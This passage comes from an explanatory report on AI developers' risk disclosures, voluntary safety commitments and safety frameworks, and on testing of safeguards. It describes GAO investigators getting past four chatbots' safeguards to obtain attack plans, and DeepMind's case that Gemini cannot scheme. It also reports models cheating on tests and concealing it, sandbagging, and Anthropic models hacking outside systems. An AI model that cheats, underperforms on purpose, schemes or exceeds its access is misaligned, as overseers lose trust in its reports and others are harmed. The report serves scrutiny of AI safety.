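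Companies that mentioned AI risk wrote mostly about legal trouble and competition, and many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about mitigation. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks in 2024 but not in the description of their business. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that even firms for which AI isn't central may see serious risks in it. Another possibility is that their lawyers added the warning because other companies had. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that companies under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressed them, so a legal duty to disclose doesn't guarantee a full account.

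Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to measure the difference between mentioning a risk and explaining it. They used one of Google's Gemini models to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Passages counted as boilerplate if they could appear unchanged in almost any report; their example is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". To count as substantive, a passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given date.

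Of the reports published in 2025, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, but Jaworski and Sutton rated only 4.3% as substantive on the subject. The 4.3% figure is probably a little low, because they gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones would not earn a substantive rating. They also caution that their finer classifications are less reliable than their count of mentions. Still, the difference is too large for these problems to account for it. Only seven reports in the whole collection described a specific incident in which AI had caused harm.

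Most companies in both studies use AI or compete with it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shareholders during the years covered. The studies still help in judging a developer's prospectus, because they show that investors can learn little from a mention of risk without details.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a count showing that Fortune 500 companies average about 13 pages on risk in their annual reports. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

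The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" made headlines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported it as Anthropic's warning to investors about its own technology. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report drawing on Politico, gives a more guarded version, in which Anthropic wrote that researchers and policymakers had warned of such consequences if people did not develop and use AI responsibly.

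The difference matters because a sentence about other people's warnings would be true even if nobody at Anthropic shared their fear. Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and also found that it dealt with existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Amodei had publicly given odds of a catastrophe, and Hubinger had written in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". If Newsbeast and Zvi describe the wording correctly, investors got a weaker account of what Anthropic's leaders believe than the public had already heard. This is a better candidate than the length of the list for a difference in what the two audiences were told. The difference would still be modest, since any investor could look up the earlier statements.

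Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the familiar style of risk factors with a mock section that began with "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic used similar wording for an ordinary business risk, telling investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

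Other parts were much more specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, and that one had gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's private information, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Few of the annual reports that Jaworski and Sutton studied contained anything comparable. These details are more useful to a reader than the line about humanity because they could not have been copied from another company's disclosures.

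Anthropic also told investors about the danger of going too slowly, which gets less attention in testimony. It said that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Zvi reports that the core of its business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Yet Anthropic warned that this process could pass hidden flaws from one model to the next, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. Anthropic presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks, according to the Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

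Anthropic's statements about slowing down are harder to reconcile. In a September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By Zvi's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would not slow the frontier on its own. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quoted him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. His promise doesn't contradict the prospectus, because a company can hold back one model until it passes its tests without trying to slow the whole industry. But someone who read only his message would probably expect Anthropic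 to give up more growth for safety than someone who had read the prospectus would.

The warnings didn't deter buyers. Moran reported that Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its projected range of $70 to $78, and that they opened at $111.50. This supports the view that disclosing risk factors does a company little harm, though it doesn't show that frightening ones help to sell shares.

OpenAI's risk factors cannot be compared in the same way because the company filed for a listing confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. In early December, a listing was only a possibility for the following year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

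### Biological misuse, as Anthropic describes it

Anthropic has discussed biological weapons with every audience for years, which makes the subject useful for comparing what it tells each one. On its Frontier Red Team's site, Anthropic describes how the software company Benchling uses Claude to help researchers structure data and generate insights faster. It then explains that malicious people could misuse the same abilities, and that it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections as a precaution. A scientist considering Claude would therefore learn about the danger along with the benefits.

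In the technical report that justified those protections, Anthropic was more doubtful about the danger, writing that the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons was "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Amodei's biological forecast to the Senate two years earlier had sounded firmer, though both statements can be true because a "substantial risk" is still uncertain. Anthropic used the uncertainty in the report to help explain why it could not easily set a numerical target for how strong its safeguards should be. In its proposals for legislation, which aim to persuade lawmakers to act, Anthropic names biological weapons first among the catastrophic risks that the rules should prioritise.

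By September 2026, Anthropic had some evidence from actual use. It announced that it had blocked people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that its latest models had stronger safeguards, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Attempting dangerous research is still far from producing a weapon, so the announcement only partly resolves the doubt in the technical report.

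On 13 October 2026, Booth-Smith told MPs that Anthropic thought its deployed models were safe and had mitigations in place. On 26 October, the company told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate. It warned that its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, might be "circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled", in the words of NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The two statements are compatible, because a company can think its models are safe and admit that it might be wrong. But the statement to investors would have been more useful to an MP deciding how far to rely on the mitigations, because it listed ways they could fail. Booth-Smith may have said more about this than the press quoted.

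MPs could also have found a real example in Anthropic's public risk report of 14 August, which disclosed that the company's bioweapon classifiers had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage had led with something else. It also matters for judging the prospectus, because a warning that safeguards might fail can mislead investors if the company knows the safeguards have already failed and doesn't tell them.

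Anthropic's statements on biological misuse appear below in date order.

| Date | Audience | The danger | The safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Lawmakers (US Senate) | A "substantial risk" that within two to three years models could supply all the missing expertise | The forecast assumes that developers add none |
| May 2025 | The public (technical report) | "Uncertain and not yet empirically established" | Should withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model |
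| After May 2025 | Customers and scientists | Malicious people could misuse the abilities that help researchers | Extra protections for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | The public | Some users attempted research that could have led to biological weapons | Anthropic blocked them and strengthened its latest models' safeguards |
| 13 October 2026 | Lawmakers (House of Commons) | "Real harm could be caused" | "We think they are safe and we have mitigations in place" |
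| 26 October 2026 | Investors | Bad actors could use its models to help develop biological weapons | People might bypass them, or they might "fail to operate as intended" |

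## Have the companies kept the safety promises they made to governments?

AI developers' main safety promises to governments are the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Both are voluntary, and no law enforces them. The companies have kept some of these promises and broken a few, but outsiders can't tell what has happened to many of the others. Several companies have also weakened the most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model they could not make safe.

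### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

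The promises also did not cover every model. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, so it did not cover a new model that merely matched that one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would set its own limit on how much risk to tolerate and publish a safety framework explaining that limit and how it would stay below it. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its limit, it would not develop or deploy the model.

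Most frameworks require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it speeds up AI research so much that an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI classes this capability as "Critical", and says in its framework that it will halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

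*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework and six that had promised to but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. 01.AI and MiniMax signed after the summit, and the count leaves out IBM and Samsung, which signed at the summit. The six missing frameworks are the clearest broken promises on either list, because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

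### The White House promises

Wang and colleagues compared the White House promises with what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, then searched each company's own documents for evidence, excluding leaks and news reports. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

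OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

| Promise | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 companies got full marks |
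| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | All 16 reported abilities |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models for dangers, with outside help | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
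| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% | No more than six companies scored above zero |

Companies scored highest on their promise to label AI-generated audio and images. Their average was inflated because many got full marks simply because they made no models that produce either. But the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%, higher than for any other promise.

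The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this promise because they score Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in one place and 100% in another, but both are lower than the average for any other promise.

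A company with a low security score may still have good security. Describing its defences in detail may help a thief, and only one of the eight promises required companies to report anything publicly. A company may also have no right to publish information it gives a government in confidence. The 53.3% average is therefore the share of the promises that companies had shown they were keeping, and they may have kept more. Still, for each security indicator, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

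Public scoring can also be too generous. All 16 companies got a point for having a forum to share information because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with the promise. When a promise is as vague as "protecting children", it's hard to say how else they should have scored it.

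None of this shows that the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' abilities, but a company trying to sell a model would do that anyway.

### How much the frameworks commit to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted these from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a statement that a company "may" do something scored lower than one that it will. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

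- identifying risks
- analysing them and deciding how much is acceptable
- reducing them
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them

| Company | Identifying | Analysing | Reducing | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
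| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The table leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver, which scored between 10% and 18% overall.

Anthropic's 26% for identifying risks shows how the scoring works. It has three parts:

- **Known risks (40% of the score).** Anthropic got 50% for covering the main risks and 25% for explaining the ones it left out, which averages 37.5%.
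- **Unknown risks (20%).** It got zero, because its framework describes no process for finding new kinds of risk.
- **Risk modelling (40%).** It got 28.5% for working out how a danger could lead to actual harm.

The sum is 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4, which rounds to 26%. Anthropic's scores in the four areas (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%) average 34%.

Which company comes first depends on the weights the researchers chose. OpenAI did better than Anthropic at identifying and analysing risks, and would lead by about 33% to 29% if governance were left out of the score. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

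The totals are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. It draws on methods that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. But a company that matched the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median, so most could promise much more than they do.

At Seoul the companies promised to keep risk below a limit, but their limits are so vague that it is very hard to show that a company has broken the promise. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

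A framework's score also doesn't measure whether the company follows the framework. In its draft framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a report on the model's tests. When xAI finalised the framework a month after the release, it removed specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues cite an analysis that found Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

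### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a wider range of behaviour. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that might escape human control, and six got an F.

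In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several of the panellists share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has asked for proof that the annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its previous index). No AI company could prove that today. A reader can't learn much from a D+ from a panel with such standards about how one company's precautions compare with what is currently possible.

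The grades, and the panel's description of existing measures as "entirely inadequate", are judgements. Readers can check other parts of the index, such as whether a company has published a policy or changed its wording. All three companies with failing grades ignored the institute's survey, as did Alibaba, so the failing grades may partly reflect missing information.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Google DeepMind answered the previous edition by saying it would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). xAI sent an apparently automated reply that read "Legacy media lies".

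### The promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute reported in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came near certain danger thresholds. It also reported that some of them made the promise depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's first safety framework, in September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues,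 2025) found provisions of this kind, explicit or implied, at six companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

Such a clause weakens a promise to pause even if it never mentions pausing. A company has to pause only when it lacks the safeguards its framework requires, so it can avoid pausing by lowering the requirement. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause even if other developers did not in February 2026, but it had already qualified that promise with such a clause sixteen months earlier.

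The table shows what five companies' frameworks said in 2025, before Anthropic's change.

| Company | Stopping | Allowance for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models if safeguards fall short | May lower safeguards if a competitor lacks equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Halt development at the Critical level | May adjust safeguards, but must stay more protective than the competitor |
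| Meta | Stop development if mitigations fail | Thresholds cover only harms the model would "uniquely enable" |
| Google DeepMind | Barely addressed | May reduce security if similar public models have less |
| xAI | "May" temporarily shut down a system | None that Williams and colleagues identified |

Anthropic argued that if it didn't withdraw the promise, the least careful developers would set the pace. That could well be true, but the company also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The same argument would have been a reason not to make it, unless Anthropic then expected its rivals or governments to follow.

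Events later in 2026 also suggest that stopping alone is less impractical than the argument implies. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and an MP's question referred to Anthropic pausing a release of its own. These decisions show that a company can hold back without a binding promise, but they don't refute Anthropic, because holding back one model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training until a problem is solved. Without a binding promise, a government also can't predict when a company will hold back. In November, Amodei promised to pace training until Anthropic was confident of safety. That sounds much like the promise Anthropic had withdrawn, but it gave no threshold that an outsider could use to hold him to it.

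It is less clear whether Anthropic has broken its Seoul promise. The promise made no exception for what competitors do, but it let companies define their own limits. A company that defines intolerable risk relative to its rivals' actions can say it remains within its limit.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their competitor clauses by arguing that safeguards do less good when an equally capable model lacks them, because a terrorist refused by one chatbot can use another. OpenAI's clause requires it to rigorously confirm that the other developer lacks comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change.

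The argument applies best to theft, because if anyone can already download a model, there is little point in spending heavily to protect another with the same abilities. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this comparison for security.

The argument is less convincing for misuse, because it assumes that a bad actor knows about the weaker model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing by using both models together. The last assumption is particularly doubtful, since models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. A company also needs to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Anthropic had trouble judging capability even in its own model. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold for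 stronger protections.

The argument mostly fails for accidents and loss of control. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more people are harmed as more people use chatbots like it, whatever a competitor does. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

Williams and colleagues also worry that a single careless company could set the standard for everyone, or that many small reductions in safeguards could add up without anyone noticing. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor is only a weak defence, because if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition.

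### Revising early frameworks

Holden Karnofsky, who defended Anthropic's new policy publicly while working there, has argued that companies should write early frameworks quickly and expect to revise them often, because nobody yet knows which precautions work. Stelling and colleagues also cite him for the view that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If finding a dangerous capability would automatically stop a project, the people running the tests could be under pressure not to find it.

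A firm rule did not stop Anthropic from being cautious with Claude Opus 4. The company was still under its stricter policy, and it applied the stronger protections before it was sure they were required. This is only a partial test, because the rule required only extra safeguards, which the company had ready. The pressure would be much greater if the rule required the company to stop training.

Frequent revision makes sense for thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing, but that doesn't justify every change the companies have made. Google DeepMind's framework once used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example to define its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In September 2025 it replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder to test. It also replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate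 governance function". xAI had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, then changed this to "may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they acknowledge that a company's internal practice may not have changed with the wording.

Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision at length, which makes it easier to assess than the others, but the explanation does not make up for the lost commitment. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive. If the company can revise the promise at that point, a government can learn little from it about what the company will do.

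## Do the safeguards work as well as the companies say?

Outsiders have shown fairly easily that some safeguards fail, but have found it very hard to establish whether the most important ones work. In 2026, American government investigators got past the safeguards on four leading chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic's AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that should have kept them contained. For other dangers, such as a model secretly working against its developer, the published evidence mostly doesn't settle whether the safeguards work.

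### How a test becomes a safety claim

A developer's claim that its safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level depends on four steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the claim false.

1. **Threat model.** The developer works out who or what might cause the harm and what they would need. If the harm can come about in another way, the later steps examine the wrong thing.
2. **Test.** Nobody can check a safeguard by letting someone build a biological weapon, so evaluators use substitute tasks. These may be too easy, too narrow or too unlike the real danger.
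3. **Result.** The model may cheat or deliberately underperform, or the testers may give up sooner than a real attacker would.
4. **Inference to real use.** Customers and staff may give the model tools it didn't have in the test, or someone may leave a safeguard switched off. The developer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can tell it.

A model can refuse almost all forbidden requests on average and still fail against a persistent attacker. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for forbidden content. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from refusals and the company may close the account, so the refusal rate alone is a poor guide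 to how long a persistent attacker would need.

A safeguard is shown to fail when the thing it should prevent happens, in a test or in use. It is shown to work in tests when it prevents that thing under conditions evaluators chose. It is not shown to work when the evidence is too thin, indirect or private to support either conclusion, though it may still work.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini

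Google DeepMind has published an unusually clear example of the whole chain. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm in this way:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
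- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months checking the premises for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

The first premise is the threat model. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal analysis behind this and called it an intuitive analogy. They also looked for counterexamples and found two disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK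 alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying bad code.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind's paper had not defined "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues defined it, for financial losses, as more than $1 billion from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both cases were accidents, and a saboteur would still have to get a harmful change approved. But if reviewers can approve a disastrous change by mistake, a saboteur may not need extraordinary skill to get one past them.

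DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues thought the stealth tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked the stealth it would need in actual use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. The tests therefore do not establish the broader claim about actual use, which is the one that would matter to a policymaker.

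Part of the difficulty was that DeepMind had not described the model's actual use in much detail. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control of products such as Search and Android. DeepMind also didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. Any favourable result may also soon be out of date, because the argument relies on the model lacking several abilities that developers are trying to improve.

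Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard appropriate to a deployment decision, and deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. If DeepMind had published only a reassuring summary, they would have had much less to criticise.

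### Models that cheat on their tests

Barrett and colleagues also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Claims that a model lacks an ability are especially vulnerable to sandbagging, because a model hiding the ability can get the same score as one without it.

CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested three of OpenAI's models and two of Anthropic's, including Mythos Preview, for cheating on tasks, and that all five tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

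A model that cheats on a test of dangerous abilities will probably score too high and so appear more dangerous than it is. But on a test of whether a model follows rules, unreported cheating could make a badly behaved model look well behaved. The institute's finding therefore casts more doubt on claims about how models behave than on claims about what they cannot do. It also makes a model's own account of its conduct poor evidence for either kind of claim.

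### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, interviewed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and told two senators in 2024 that developers knew their models were not fully reliable but "may not advertise these limitations", as quoted in Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. GAO tested the products itself in 2026.

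In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026. They used two imaginary attacks: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

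The safeguards on all four chatbots responded, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them every time. Within 12 hours of testing each chatbot, they had information that could be used in an attack, including a method and a location. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable. It withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

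Answers described as "largely viable" could still contain mistakes. One proposed date did not match its intended event, and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). For safety reasons, GAO changed some of its checks and did not test every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

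Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, said that a terrorist could log on and in less than 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook". Her claim goes further than GAO's. GAO's investigators had filled out the plans using outside sources and their own experience, and GAO warned that the time needed would vary with the user's experience and the topic. An amateur might take much longer, or fail to notice which details were wrong.

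Anthropic objected that there were too few tests for statistical significance or for comparisons between chatbots, and GAO agreed on both points. But one success is enough to prove that an investigator can get past a safeguard, so GAO did show that the safeguards on all four products could fail for these two kinds of attack. Four tests can't show how often other people would succeed or which company's safeguards are best. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system.

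### The companies' replies to GAO

The companies' best objection is that GAO had no baseline. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the tests did not measure "uplift", the advantage a chatbot gives a person over what they could do without one. To measure it, GAO could have given the same task to people with ordinary internet access and to similar people who also had a chatbot, then compared their plans. IBTimes UK reported that GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its remit.

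GAO's tests therefore show that the safeguards failed, but not how much danger the failures added. Anthropic was right to distinguish the two, but the failures still count against any claim that the safeguards reliably block such requests. All four chatbots had refused or removed some of this material, so their developers presumably thought it was worth blocking.

Anthropic also said it could not verify the findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says the company wrote to GAO asking for more detail so it could reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards. Outside evaluators often make the same complaint about developers. GAO had a good reason to keep its methods from the public, but that reason does not apply to a company that could fix the weakness. OpenAI evidently had enough information to rerun the requests made to ChatGPT.

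OpenAI said that three of ChatGPT's original responses had fallen short of its policies. IBTimes UK reported that 325 responses were reviewed, so by OpenAI's count fewer than 1% failed. GAO nevertheless maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack. OpenAI was grading the responses against its policies, while GAO was assessing what an attacker would have at the end. GAO's measure is more relevant for a safeguard against terrorism, but OpenAI fairly complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own.

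Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the GAO report, described a similar conversation with a company he did not name. Its representatives had said that of more than 300 prompts, about a third were answered harmlessly, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something safer. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh told an interviewer, according to FedScoop. He added that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

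Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any single protection can be defeated, so it uses several layers. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But layers that share a weakness are not independent, and an attacker who gets past one may well get past the others. A layer that acts after the user has read the answer might help identify an attacker, but it can't take the information back. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

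SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that its moderation varies by account and that GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be a sensible general policy, but it isn't very reassuring about an American attacker who pays for an account.

All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring. A test of old models can't prove that current ones are unsafe, and neither of GAO's scenarios involved biological weapons. The results therefore don't contradict Booth-Smith's statement to MPs in October that Anthropic's deployed models were safe, unless he meant that no determined user could get dangerous help from them. But a new model makes old successes as outdated as old failures, so a developer that relies on tests of an earlier model has to explain why the results still apply.

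GAO's random assignment could not show differences between companies, but other tests have. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 by simulating users who were planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. On average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases. If each chatbot faced the same number of requests, the other nine discouraged it in about 5% of cases on average.

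Some of this help may have added little. ChatGPT, for example, provided campus maps, which people can often find online. The differences still suggest that weak safeguards are partly a company's choice. GAO's success against Claude doesn't contradict Claude's better result, because a safeguard can deter many users and still fail against a skilled investigator who keeps trying.

### The attacks disclosed in July 2026

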